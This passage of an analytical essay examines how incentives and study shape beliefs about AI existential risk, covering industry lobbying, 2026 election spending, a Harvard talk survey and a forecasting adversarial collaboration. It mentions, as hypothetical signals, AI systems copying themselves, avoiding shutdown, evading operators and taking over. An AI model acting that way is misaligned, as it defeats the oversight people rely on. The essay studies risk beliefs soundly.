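His diagnosis of himself also calls for some caution, because he wrote it after changing his mind. People who have abandoned an opinion can easily find unflattering causes for it, as they do for their opponents' opinions. Self-image also can't be the whole explanation. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour. All three had built their careers on neural networks and saw the same chatbots appear, but only Bengio and Hinton became alarmed.

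### Researchers

AI researchers have long had another reason to play down talk of machines smarter than people. The field's founders made grand predictions that failed. In 1973, after a harshly critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill, Britain's Science Research Council sharply cut its support for AI. Another slump followed in the late 1980s. Researchers who lived through these "AI winters" learned that promising superhuman machines could bring ridicule and then budget cuts. They could protect the field's reputation by dismissing superintelligence, whether or not they had studied the danger.

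This incentive is weaker now that AI has impressive results and plenty of funding. But a researcher who accepts the argument may still have to change subjects, and regulation could restrict academic experiments as well as commercial ones.

Onlookers can't easily avoid the problem by asking experts. Unlike the doctors who studied lung cancer, who didn't grow tobacco, many of the people who know most about advanced AI systems also build them.

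### How denial can spread through an organisation

An employee who wants to avoid bad news may find it easier if her colleagues avoid it too. Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, modeled mathematically when this happens. He left out the usual explanations for conformity. Everyone in the model sees the same news, so nobody can learn by copying others, and working alongside others doesn't make anyone more productive. People influence one another only because each gains or loses from what the others do.

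In a simplified hypothetical case, an employee learns that her company's main project will do harm. She can accept the news and stop working on the project, or put the news out of her mind and carry on.

- Carrying on costs her 1 in effort now, and the harm from her own work will cost her 5 later.
- If her colleagues carry on, the harm from their work will cost her another 5.
- While she waits, every unit of loss she expects causes her half a unit of dread, and every unit of gain she expects gives her half a unit of pleasure.
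- If she puts the news out of her mind, she expects the project to bring her a gain of 10, so she enjoys 5 units of pleasure while she waits.

Adding these up gives her total in each case:

| | Colleagues stop | Colleagues carry on |
|---|---|---|
| She accepts the news and stops | 0 | −7.5 |
| She ignores the news and carries on | −1 | −6 |

An employee does better by stopping if her colleagues stop, but by ignoring the bad news if they carry on, because accepting it would mean dreading harm she can't prevent. Two companies with identical staff and news could therefore behave in opposite ways, and everyone at the company in denial would be worse off.

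Bénabou calls this "mutually assured delusion", and it happens only when other people's denial does harm. But if a football team trains hard despite poor odds, each player's chances improve, so each has less to dread and can face the odds more honestly.

In Bénabou's model, denial spreads most easily in ventures that use new and complex technology, usually make money and have a small chance of ending in disaster. It also spreads more easily among people who can't leave without losing their savings or reputation. AI companies that pay their staff partly in shares fit this description well. Attitudes should also spread mainly from the top down, because workers can lose their jobs if their manager is deluded, whereas the manager loses much less if the workers are. Once a group is in denial, its members may refuse to listen to anyone who raises the bad news again. Bénabou therefore sees a case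 for protecting whistle-blowers and appointing devil's advocates in advance.

Some of Bénabou's evidence comes from the American housing crash. One study he cites found that managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely to buy a home at the peak of the bubble, and slower to sell when prices fell, than property lawyers or analysts who covered other industries. They risked their own money, so they can't simply have been deceiving their customers. However, people who were already optimistic about housing may have been more likely to take those jobs. Bénabou also acknowledges that nobody had yet formally studied this kind of thinking across a whole firm.

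At least some people in AI companies have heard the warnings about AI risk and are willing to repeat them, so these companies don't look much like firms where nobody mentions bad news. Huamani (2026) reports in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in alarm after three years there. OpenAI employees objected so strongly to political donations by the company's president, Greg Brockman, that he withdrew a planned $25 million.

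### Companies and paid doubt

Investors have a financial interest in how seriously governments take AI risk. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*. A law that delayed the company's next model could cost its shareholders a lot of money.

Industries in this position have sometimes paid to spread doubt. From the 1950s, tobacco companies promoted the idea that the link between smoking and cancer was still uncertain, to delay regulation. Other industries later used the same strategy on acid rain and global warming. ExxonMobil cast doubt on climate science in its publicity while its own scientists confirmed it. This kind of scepticism is a political tool, meant to delay regulation rather than to find out what is true. Companies can also use honest sceptics' work this way, with or without their consent.

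The strategy could work even better for AI. Nobody can safely build a superintelligent system to test whether it is dangerous, so doubts about the danger would be hard to settle. The AI winters left many sincere sceptics for companies to quote, and some AI companies run the search engines and social networks where people would look for answers. But as of 2018, nobody was running an advertising campaign against the idea of dangerous superintelligence, and much of the scepticism appeared in ordinary academic debate.

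Since then, AI companies have started spending heavily on politics. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on lobbying the US federal government between July and September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) puts the total in the companies' own filings at $5.79 million and attributes the gap to different accounting methods. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter.

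These totals don't measure efforts to make people doubt existential risk. According to Infobae, the subjects Anthropic reported included children's online safety, export controls and who pays for data centres' electricity. OpenAI's included cybersecurity tests and safety oversight.

Much more money went into the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future, a political network that wants light federal regulation, spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Its backers include Brockman and the investor Marc Andreessen. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how such groups copied the cryptocurrency industry's method of collecting a huge sum, punishing candidates who favour unwelcome rules and rewarding potential allies in both parties. This can work without changing anyone's mind about the danger.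 A legislator who privately puts the risk at 10% may still decide that a bill isn't worth facing millions of dollars of hostile advertising.

Public First, which supports stricter rules, says it spent even more, over $63 million. Its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. POGO quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group campaigning for secure AI, as saying that "all of the money" is on the side of no regulation, but that is not true of these two networks.

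### Politicians

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law and ran for Congress. In his Democratic primary, Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost with 35% of the vote to the winner's 39%, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, which summarizes figures from CNBC. Other politicians could conclude that writing AI laws attracts either well-funded opponents or well-funded supporters.

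Voters may matter more to politicians than either network. In an exit poll cited by NDTV Profit, two-thirds of voters said AI will do society more harm than good. In a CNBC survey, 52% of registered voters wanted companies to pause advanced AI development until Congress passes rules. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, thinks members of Congress now fear displeasing voters more than they fear the industry's money. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested races in the general election, which suggests the groups knew how unpopular their cause had become.

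The money didn't reliably win politicians' agreement either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, a candidate for governor of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, another major beneficiary, said that AI could cure cancer but "could also destroy our kids".

None of these pressures rewards a politician for studying the AI risk argument. Politicians who depend on the industry's money gain by calling the danger remote, while those who depend on anxious voters gain by repeating the warnings. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia told supporters that technology billionaires build bunkers while warning that their own creation could cause human extinction. A senator who had never read Carlsmith could make the same appeal just as effectively.

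Rivalry between countries gives politicians another reason not to act. If one country slows down alone, it alone loses out, and the danger hardly falls because its rivals continue. Leading the Future's strategist Zac Moffatt appealed to this concern when he spoke of the chance to "continue leading the world in AI", as Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports. A politician who is uncomfortable believing in a danger and doing nothing about it might start to doubt the danger, but she could also seek an agreement with rival countries. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that the British politician Darren Jones has called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence.

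### The public

Private citizens gain almost nothing personally from studying the argument, and thinking about extinction is unpleasant. Bénabou's model seems to predict widespread denial in this situation. He lists global warming and the quality of government as problems that affect everyone but that no individual can do much to change, and existential risk from AI is the same kind of problem. Yet most Americans in the Quinnipiac poll were concerned about human survival.

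One possible explanation is that people deny bad news only when they have something pleasant to believe instead. The employee in the example ignored the bad news because she could look forward to a large gain. Many people don't expect to gain from AI. Someone who thinks AI will take her job and raise her electricity bill has no such hope to protect, and may even welcome another reason to oppose it. In the CNBC survey, 63% said they would oppose an AI data centre within 10 miles of their home. People who dislike AI for such reasons can accept the most frightening claim about it without examining it.

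People also lose nothing by telling a pollster they are concerned. Someone may avoid reading about extinction because it frightens her and still say she is concerned when asked.

### Incentives to worry

In the early 2000s, hardly anyone could make a living from working on the dangers of AI. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and a handful of others argued that superintelligence could be dangerous, and supporters with ordinary jobs later donated part of their pay to support his research institute. Money can't explain why these people believed in the danger.

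Funding could explain some of the belief in AI existential risk today. Foundations now pay for research, courses and campaigns on AI safety, and Carlsmith wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders. A graduate can take an introductory course, win a grant and soon earn a living from the subject, perhaps before weighing the main objections. If she later decides that the argument's third premise is false, she will have to tell her funder that her work matters less than she had claimed. An onlooker should therefore discount her alarm in the same way they would discount an AI executive's reassurance.

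Funders sometimes pay for criticism of their own views. Some have supported Thorstad's work, and in 2022 the FTX Future Fund announced large prizes for arguments that would change its views about AI, though it collapsed before awarding any. Prizes like these help, but winning one doesn't lead to a career as a critic, whereas a researcher who is worried about AI risk can apply for another grant.

Status can matter as much as money. Someone whose friends all expect a catastrophe may find it less embarrassing to put the risk at 20% than at 0.1%. Bénabou mentions a variant of his model that could apply to such a group, in which people who hate disappointment more than they enjoy hope may settle into collective "defensive pessimism", expecting the worst to avoid being let down. He thinks this is less common in practice than shared optimism.

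Working to prevent human extinction also gives people a sense of importance. Bengio's remark that people want to see themselves as good, with a virtuous purpose, applies to AI safety researchers at least as well as to the people who build AI. A safety researcher who stops believing the argument may lose her job, her purpose and many of her friends. Bengio accepts that he probably still has biases, and he has more to lose than most because he is one of the best-known people warning about the danger. He thinks that being certain of doom and ridiculing the worry as science fiction are equally incompatible with an open mind.

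However, nobody wants the AI risk argument to be true in the way an executive may want it to be false, because even a safety researcher who is right about the danger may die from it along with everyone else. Bengio writes that on some days he wishes he could brush away his thoughts about the danger.

Critics also accuse AI companies of using the danger as advertising. A product that could destroy the world sounds powerful, which may appeal to investors, and a company that warns about it sounds responsible. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, says that Anthropic used a "veneer of safety" to market itself. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* traces the story of a coming superintelligence to "particular corridors of power" rather than to scientific consensus.

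The idea is much older than the AI companies, though. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good, who had no commercial interest in such a machine, wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. People inside the companies also seem to take the prospect seriously. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the US Congress in 2024 that outsiders often regard talk of human-level AI as a marketing ploy, while the companies' scientists and engineers pursue it as an entirely serious goal.

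The warnings have worked badly as advertising to the public. Rick Claypool of the consumer group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies underestimated how much people despise AI systems that are said to threaten their jobs and "maybe kill us all". The warnings may still help the companies attract investors and staff.

Another version of the charge is that companies want regulation that will hurt their competitors, as Ng suspects. Scott Wiener, a candidate Public First helped to elect, wrote California's law on advanced AI, which puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a law is a poor way to keep small rivals out, but a large company might support moderate rules to avoid stricter ones. Mint reports that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, accuses Anthropic of trying to weaken proposed laws in California and New York while publicly supporting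 stronger oversight. None of these charges is evidence about whether the danger is real.

### Leaders who warn and build

In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Few people had more to gain financially from dismissing the danger, so their signatures suggest that financial stakes don't by themselves decide what people believe.

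The Center for AI Safety organised that statement, and in November 2026 it organised another, this time against Anthropic. *The MisAnthropic Statement* charges that the company warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". In The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), the physicist Max Tegmark accuses Anthropic's leaders of warning the public about extinction within a decade while boasting to investors that self-improvement is their competitive advantage. Mint reports that the company's filing for its share offering describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of its AI model, Claude, can help build the next. In February 2026, Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause development on its own if its safety measures were inadequate.

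The same technology can be profitable and dangerous, so the leaders may believe what they tell both audiences. The signatories' complaint is mainly about what the company does, which is why people who disagree about the danger could sign together. They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, who has long been sceptical about superintelligence, and Dietterich, who had objected to the "AI-doomer" perspective of the survey of AI researchers. Nate Soares, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it with today's methods, also signed. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that people who want AI built as fast as possible signed too. The critics also have incentives, since some signatories run AI companies and the Center needs donors who care about AI safety.

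Company leaders who warn about AI risk while building AI don't fit Bénabou's model, in which anyone who accepts the bad news stops work on the project. They could be insincere, but Amodei left OpenAI after disagreements that included its approach to safety, and founded Anthropic in 2021, so he was worried before he had a trillion-dollar company to protect. In this respect he resembles the advisers in the commission experiments who saw the evidence before they learned which answer would earn the commission.

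A more charitable explanation is that the leaders think their rivals will build the technology anyway, and that a careful company should be among those in front. A company can therefore sincerely want everyone to slow down but refuse to do so alone. *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025) presents making useful products and speaking honestly about the risks as parts of the same mission. An Anthropic spokesperson quoted by City AM said the world would benefit if the industry had a lawful, verifiable way to pace the release of powerful models together.

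This reasoning may be correct, but it depends on a judgement that money could easily distort. Suppose the risk of catastrophe would be 10% if a company stayed out of the race. By joining, it speeds up its rivals, which adds one percentage point, but its safety work removes two. The risk is then 9%, so the company should join. If its safety work removes only half a point, the risk is 10.5%, and it should stay out. The company's leader could sign a warning about extinction in either case. Nobody can measure how much the safety work reduces the risk, and Kunda's theory predicts that people will lean towards the answer they want when the evidence is this vague. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, seems to mean something similar when he warns of a company "that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

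Incentives may therefore affect what people do about the danger more than whether they believe in it. OpenAI's chief executive signed the 2023 warning, but its president later gave $25 million to the network that wants lighter regulation. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, similar shares of researchers in industry and academia named existential risk as their main worry. This is some further support, because the share in industry should have been clearly lower if working for a company made people much less willing to believe in the danger.

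Neither piece of evidence is strong. The three leaders who signed in 2023 aren't typical of people with a financial stake, and Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg, whose stake was just as large, publicly dismissed such fears in 2017. A respondent's main worry in the survey is only a rough guide to how likely they think extinction is. Some worried researchers also join AI companies to work on safety, which would raise the share of industry researchers who are worried and could hide an effect of pay on everyone else there.

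## Does studying the argument change people's minds?

The claim about incentives assumes that studying the argument would change what people believe. If people who study the AI risk argument mostly keep their earlier views, a lack of incentive can explain why others haven't read it, but not why they reject it.

Whether studying the argument changes people's minds seems to depend heavily on who studies it. At a public talk in 2026, many people who had heard little about the argument became more worried in about an hour. In 2023, a group of sceptics, most of them superforecasters, spent two months on the subject and hardly changed their views.

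### Newcomers at a public talk

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He summarised the case for danger in about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments he collected beforehand. One was that language models may be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI, because they learn from human writing and so may understand human values better. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes.

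*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers that 89 audience members gave before and after the event. The main question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. People chose from seven ranges. The median answer moved from 40–60% to 60–80%, or from 50% to 70% using the midpoint of each range.

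The ranges make this change look bigger than it was. The mean rose by only six percentage points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people chose the same range both times. The people who moved were mostly those who had heard least about the subject:

| Heard or read about the argument before | People | Moved up | No change | Moved down | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
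| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

One more person had heard nothing at all. The talk affected newcomers most, probably because the others had already had a chance to react to the argument. The experts' results show very little, because the 20% who moved down were two people. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate objections such as the one about language models, but nobody asked those two experts for their reasons.

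Chance probably doesn't explain the overall shift. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 moved up. Kestin and Soares calculate that this result is 3,734 times more likely if each of these people had an 83% chance of moving up than if they were equally likely to move either way. This calculation doesn't explain why people moved. Some may have felt that a higher answer was expected of them after the talk. Soares was both the speaker and one of the researchers, and no control group answered the same questions twice without hearing him. About half of the roughly 180 people who attended are missing from the comparison, and some of them may have left because they were unconvinced.

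Before the talk, people who had heard a great deal about the argument were no more worried than people who had heard a little. Afterwards, the newcomers were more worried than the people who knew the subject well. If study steadily raised people's estimates of the risk, those who had heard more should have arrived with higher estimates. But everybody had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, so the newcomers were probably much more worried than most people who have heard little about AI risk. Kestin and Soares also waited until after the event to ask how much people had already heard, and the hour of discussion may have changed people's answers.

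The newcomers also became more confident in their estimates, by an average of 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares regard this as a sign that people were really updating their beliefs, but a good speaker could equally have caused it. Scott Alexander felt sure of Velikovsky's version of ancient history until he read the rebuttals, and an hour that begins with one side's case leaves little time for those. Surveying the same people six months later, once they'd had time to come across rebuttals, would have been more informative.

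### Sceptics who studied for two months

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters and subject experts estimated risks to humanity and tried to persuade each other. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. Neither group persuaded the other much. Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never really encountered the arguments about AI, and that a couple of months wasn't enough to absorb them while also discussing a dozen other questions.

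The institute designed its next project partly to test this. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to state each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence should change their minds. The team recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. It also recruited a "concerned" group of 11 AI safety researchers and other well-informed people whom it expected to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of this group.

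The work lasted eight weeks, in April and May 2023. The sceptics read Holden Karnofsky's long series of essays on why this century could be the most important in history, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists, including one from DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarise the other's position. The institute paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week, so they all had an incentive to look. The median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

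The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The concerned group's median was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 170 times as high at the end.

Little of even this small convergence came from the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six lowered theirs because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after GPT-4's release. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one only corrected a typing error. The sceptics' mean estimate fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

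### Did they understand each other?

At the end, participants wrote down the three best arguments for each side. The sceptics' summaries of the concerned side's case included the difficulty of aligning AI systems, the possibility of instrumental convergence, and the commercial pressure to be careless. Summarising the sceptics' case, the concerned participants wrote that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everybody is very hard, and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. Each side's summary of the other's arguments largely matched the other's own list, so Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that a lack of engagement caused the disagreement.

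The researchers call their evidence "moderate" in the body of the report and "strong" in its conclusion. "Moderate" is fairer, because they judged the summaries themselves, without the blind ratings that Brand and colleagues used, and because the summaries had gaps. A reader who commented on the study online noticed that the concerned group's first argument, that survival would require many things to go right, was missing from the sceptics' summary. The concerned group's list had no heading for two of the sceptics' arguments, that there is little reason to expect AI systems to want to harm people and that 2100 is too soon. A few individual answers mentioned these arguments, but both turned out to be among the most important disagreements in the project.

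Still, it would be hard to say the sceptics dismissed the argument without studying it. They had restated it, defended their objections against people who knew the subject well, and read the replies, which is more than most people on either side of the debate have done.

The result doesn't show that study rarely changes minds, because Rosenberg and colleagues chose sceptics who still put the risk below 1% in a tournament that included months of discussion. Anyone the argument had easily persuaded in 2022 would not have qualified. Together with the Harvard survey, this suggests that people may react most when they first meet the argument, and that those it doesn't convince then tend to stay unconvinced.

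The sceptics' 0.12% also covers fewer outcomes than the AI risk argument does. In this project, an existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A permanent AI takeover that left billions of people alive and prosperous wouldn't count, although it would be an existential catastrophe in Carlsmith's sense. So the 0.12% isn't comparable with the 5% that the median AI researcher gave for extinction or severe disempowerment. The gap between the groups was smaller when the question was whether AI would cause the deaths of more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median sceptic said 1% and the median concerned participant said 32%.

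This kind of stubbornness also occurs outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had worked with their opponents on various subjects, reports that about 34% described some change in their beliefs, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated. The scholars rarely gave up their original theories.

### What divided the groups

The sceptics also expected AI to become powerful. Their median probability that AI will outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of cognitive work by 2100 was 90%, slightly above the concerned group's 88%. But they expected that many important tasks would still need people, that robotics would progress slowly, and that businesses would take a long time to adopt what laboratories invent. When asked in what year AI will have displaced humans as the main force shaping the future, the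 median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450, while three sceptics said it would never happen.

Much of the disagreement was therefore about timing. Participants also estimated the chance that AI will cause at least one of several very bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a collapse in human wellbeing. These are the medians:

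| Period | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Any time in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't add up exactly. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance of a disaster on this scale hasn't dismissed the danger from AI. Several sceptics said their own estimates were worryingly high, and one said they considered a 1% risk high.

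The groups also disagreed about what goals AI systems will have. The sceptics thought that an advanced AI could have a vast range of goals, few of which would involve getting rid of people. One of them pointed out that nobody tries to hunt down every last cockroach, even though people dislike them. Concerned participants replied that an AI could wipe people out without disliking them, either as a side effect of using the planet's resources or because they might get in its way. Both groups had heard both sides of this dispute, which concerns the argument's third premise and which Thorstad has pursued in print.

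Sceptics and concerned participants also combined the steps differently. Sceptics typically listed the things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants listed the things that would have to go right for it to survive. Two people could therefore agree about every step and still reach very different estimates. For example, there might be five independent steps, each with a 30% chance of going badly. If all five must go badly to cause a catastrophe, its probability is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If all five must go well to avoid one, the probability of survival is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, which leaves an 83% chance of catastrophe. Ng's illustrative estimate of one in 10 million combines steps the way the sceptics did.

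The right structure depends on what would happen by default if people built AI systems much more capable than themselves. The two groups relied on different precedents. The sceptics pointed out that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has been around for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned participants pointed to the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. Each group thought the other was making the extraordinary claim. *Why They Disagree* likewise traces podcast guests' disagreement about existential risk to different assumptions about cause and effect.

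The sceptics also distrusted long theoretical arguments in general. When the Forecasting Research Institute published a summary of the study, one reader replied that they were right to, because long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong. He wrote that when such an argument fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records, this is an extremely strong sign that it isn't good enough. He added that safety researchers have more reason to be biased, since they would be among the most important people in history if they were right, while superforecasters lose little by raising their estimates to 2%.

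His conclusion is too strong, because a forecaster's refusal to change her forecast is informative only if a sound argument would have changed it. Someone who distrusts all arguments of this type might keep her forecast 95% of the time if the argument fails and 80% of the time if it holds. An onlooker who gave the argument a 50% chance of failing would then raise that to only 54% after seeing her refuse. Her rule of distrusting such arguments may have served her well, but mostly on questions about politics and world events that resolve within two years. Rosenberg and colleagues say there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technological change well over many decades. That lack of evidence is also a problem for the concerned group's 20% forecast.

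Neither group trusted the other's judgement much. The project asked participants how their estimates of the risk would change if at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Soares, said by 2030 that they had halved their own. The median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. One sceptic explained that these researchers seem to think very differently from him, so if they can't convince him now, he isn't sure he should follow them when they change their minds.

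### What would change the sceptics' minds

Although the sceptics gave little weight to theory, they said that certain events before the end of 2030 would make them much more worried:

- An evaluator such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, concludes that the best models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. The median sceptic would rise from 0.1% to 1%, but thought this only 1% likely.
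- AI causes two disasters within three years. The first kills at least 10,000 people or does $1 billion of damage, and the second is at least ten times as large. The median sceptic would rise to 1.3%, but thought this about 0.25% likely.
- An AI system, acting on its own initiative, changes or heavily influences the result of a democratic election. The median sceptic would rise to at least 1%, but thought this less than 0.5% likely.

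All of these events would raise the typical sceptic's estimate about tenfold and still leave it far below the concerned group's. To be consistent, sceptics with estimates that low had to consider such events unlikely. But unlike people whose low estimates keep them from looking at the argument, and so never change, these sceptics had studied it and named in advance the evidence that would show they were wrong.

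It is less clear that the two groups would ever converge. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the question about self-copying AI was the best one for reducing disagreement, and illustrated it with a typical pair. A concerned participant they call Yael put the risk at 22.9%, and a sceptic they call Blake put it at 0.2%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If the evaluators find these abilities, Yael would rise to 30.5% and Blake would barely move, widening the gap to about 30 points. If the evaluators don't find them, Yael would fall to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19. Yael and Blake's combined views give the first outcome a 22% chance, so the expected gap is about 21.7 points. The question would therefore narrow the gap by about one point on average, mainly because Yael would become less concerned if the evaluators didn't find these abilities.

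Progress in mathematics would barely change the sceptics' estimate of the risk. The project asked whether AI would, by 2030, solve the Collatz conjecture or one of the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's list or the Millennium Prize list. The sceptics gave this a 20% chance, twice the concerned group's estimate. But they expected to put the risk at 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it didn't. The small difference is understandable, because they already expected AI to outdo people at most cognitive work this century, and a proof is no evidence that an AI will seek power.

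But people are not very good at predicting what will change their minds. After ten minutes on the question about the two disasters, concerned participants gave a median 37% risk of existential catastrophe if the disasters occurred. After about an hour, their median was 17%, lower than the 25% they had started with. They also often said that particular policies would hardly affect their estimates, yet several lowered their estimates during the project because of the political response to GPT-4. Sceptics who watched an AI system evade its operators might change their estimates much more than they had predicted, or decide that the case was less impressive than it had sounded in the question.

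A change of mind among their peers would also have moved the sceptics. If the median superforecaster put the risk at 5% or more in 2030, the median sceptic would go up to 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions from the 2022 tournament whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall, but these early results don't show whether superforecasters have changed their estimates of extinction risk.

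Superforecasters and experts both underestimated the speed of AI progress on at least one question. Superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that level in 2025, as Kestin and Soares mention. The experts were closer, but predicting the speed of progress correctly doesn't mean someone is right about whether it ends in catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a plan to use the tournament's 2030 questions to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on long-term existential risks.

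### How selection can link study with worry

Most evidence on whether studying AI risk makes people more worried comes from comparing people who have studied it with people who haven't, rather than from following the same people over time. For example, Grace and colleagues found that researchers who had thought more about AI's effects were more worried. Such a comparison can show a large gap even if studying has no effect.

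Imagine 1,000 people, of whom 200 start out thinking that the risk is 20% and 800 that it is 2%. Worried people are more likely to read about it, so half of the first group and 5% of the second study the argument. That makes 100 worried readers and 40 unworried ones. Nobody changes their mind. The readers' average estimate is then

(100 × 20% + 40 × 2%) / 140 ≈ 15%

and the average among the 860 people who didn't read is

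(100 × 20% + 760 × 2%) / 860 ≈ 4%

A pollster who surveyed these people afterwards would find that those who had studied the argument put the risk almost four times as high as the others did. Although nobody had learned anything that mattered to them, she might conclude that the others were unconcerned because they didn't know the argument.

Studying the argument could even lower people's estimates of the risk, despite the gap she sees. If reading the argument and the replies to it had halved every reader's estimate, the readers' average would be about 7%, still well above the 4% average among those who hadn't read them.

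Selection continues after people have studied the argument. Someone who concludes that the risk is 20% may spend years working on it, while someone who concludes that it is 1% usually goes back to what they were doing before. If 100 people study the argument and half settle on 20% and half on 1%, their average estimate is 10.5%. If half of the worried people then take jobs in AI safety but only one in ten of the others does, the average among those who take these jobs is about 17%. Asking the people who know the most about the argument would mean asking the people in these jobs.

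In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Hardly anyone knows the argument better than these people, and their median is five times that of AI researchers in general. But we would expect a median of 25% whether the argument persuades most people who study it or a worried minority makes a career of it. The organisers acknowledged that respondents had probably already decided that existential risks deserve special attention. The organisers had also chosen whom to invite, and one critic complained that they mostly invited people who shared a particular set of ideas.

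The spread of the answers, from 5% to 95%, is more revealing than the median. The middle half ran from 14% to 50%. Even among people who work on the subject and often know one another, familiarity with the argument hasn't produced agreement on whether catastrophe is unlikely or close to certain. The lowest answer, 5%, equals the typical AI researcher's. Lower answers are probably missing because people with very low estimates rarely become leaders in AI safety, since the sceptics in the 2023 project studied the argument closely and still ended up below 5%.

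The same process could make AI developers less worried as a group. If alarmed engineers leave AI companies, those who remain will be calmer on average, whether or not working there makes anyone complacent.

### How to separate the causes

Researchers can remove the selection problem by randomly assigning what people read. Hoes and Gilardi did this with news headlines, and their results suggest that exposure can cause some worry, so the shift at Harvard may not have been due only to an unusual audience. But headlines give the argument's conclusion without its premises. Field's randomly assigned passages conveyed more than headlines do, but his experiment was too small and too brief to be conclusive. Trippenbach and colleagues studied which messages raise concern, but a message can do that without helping anyone judge whether the concern is justified.

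A better experiment would vary the incentive to study as well as the material. Researchers could draw 2,000 people at random from the public and offer all of them a free 20-hour course on the AI risk argument. They would also offer a randomly chosen half $600 for completing it. Suppose 60% of the people offered money take the course, compared with 10% of the others. The 50-percentage-point difference would directly measure how much incentives affect whether people study the argument.

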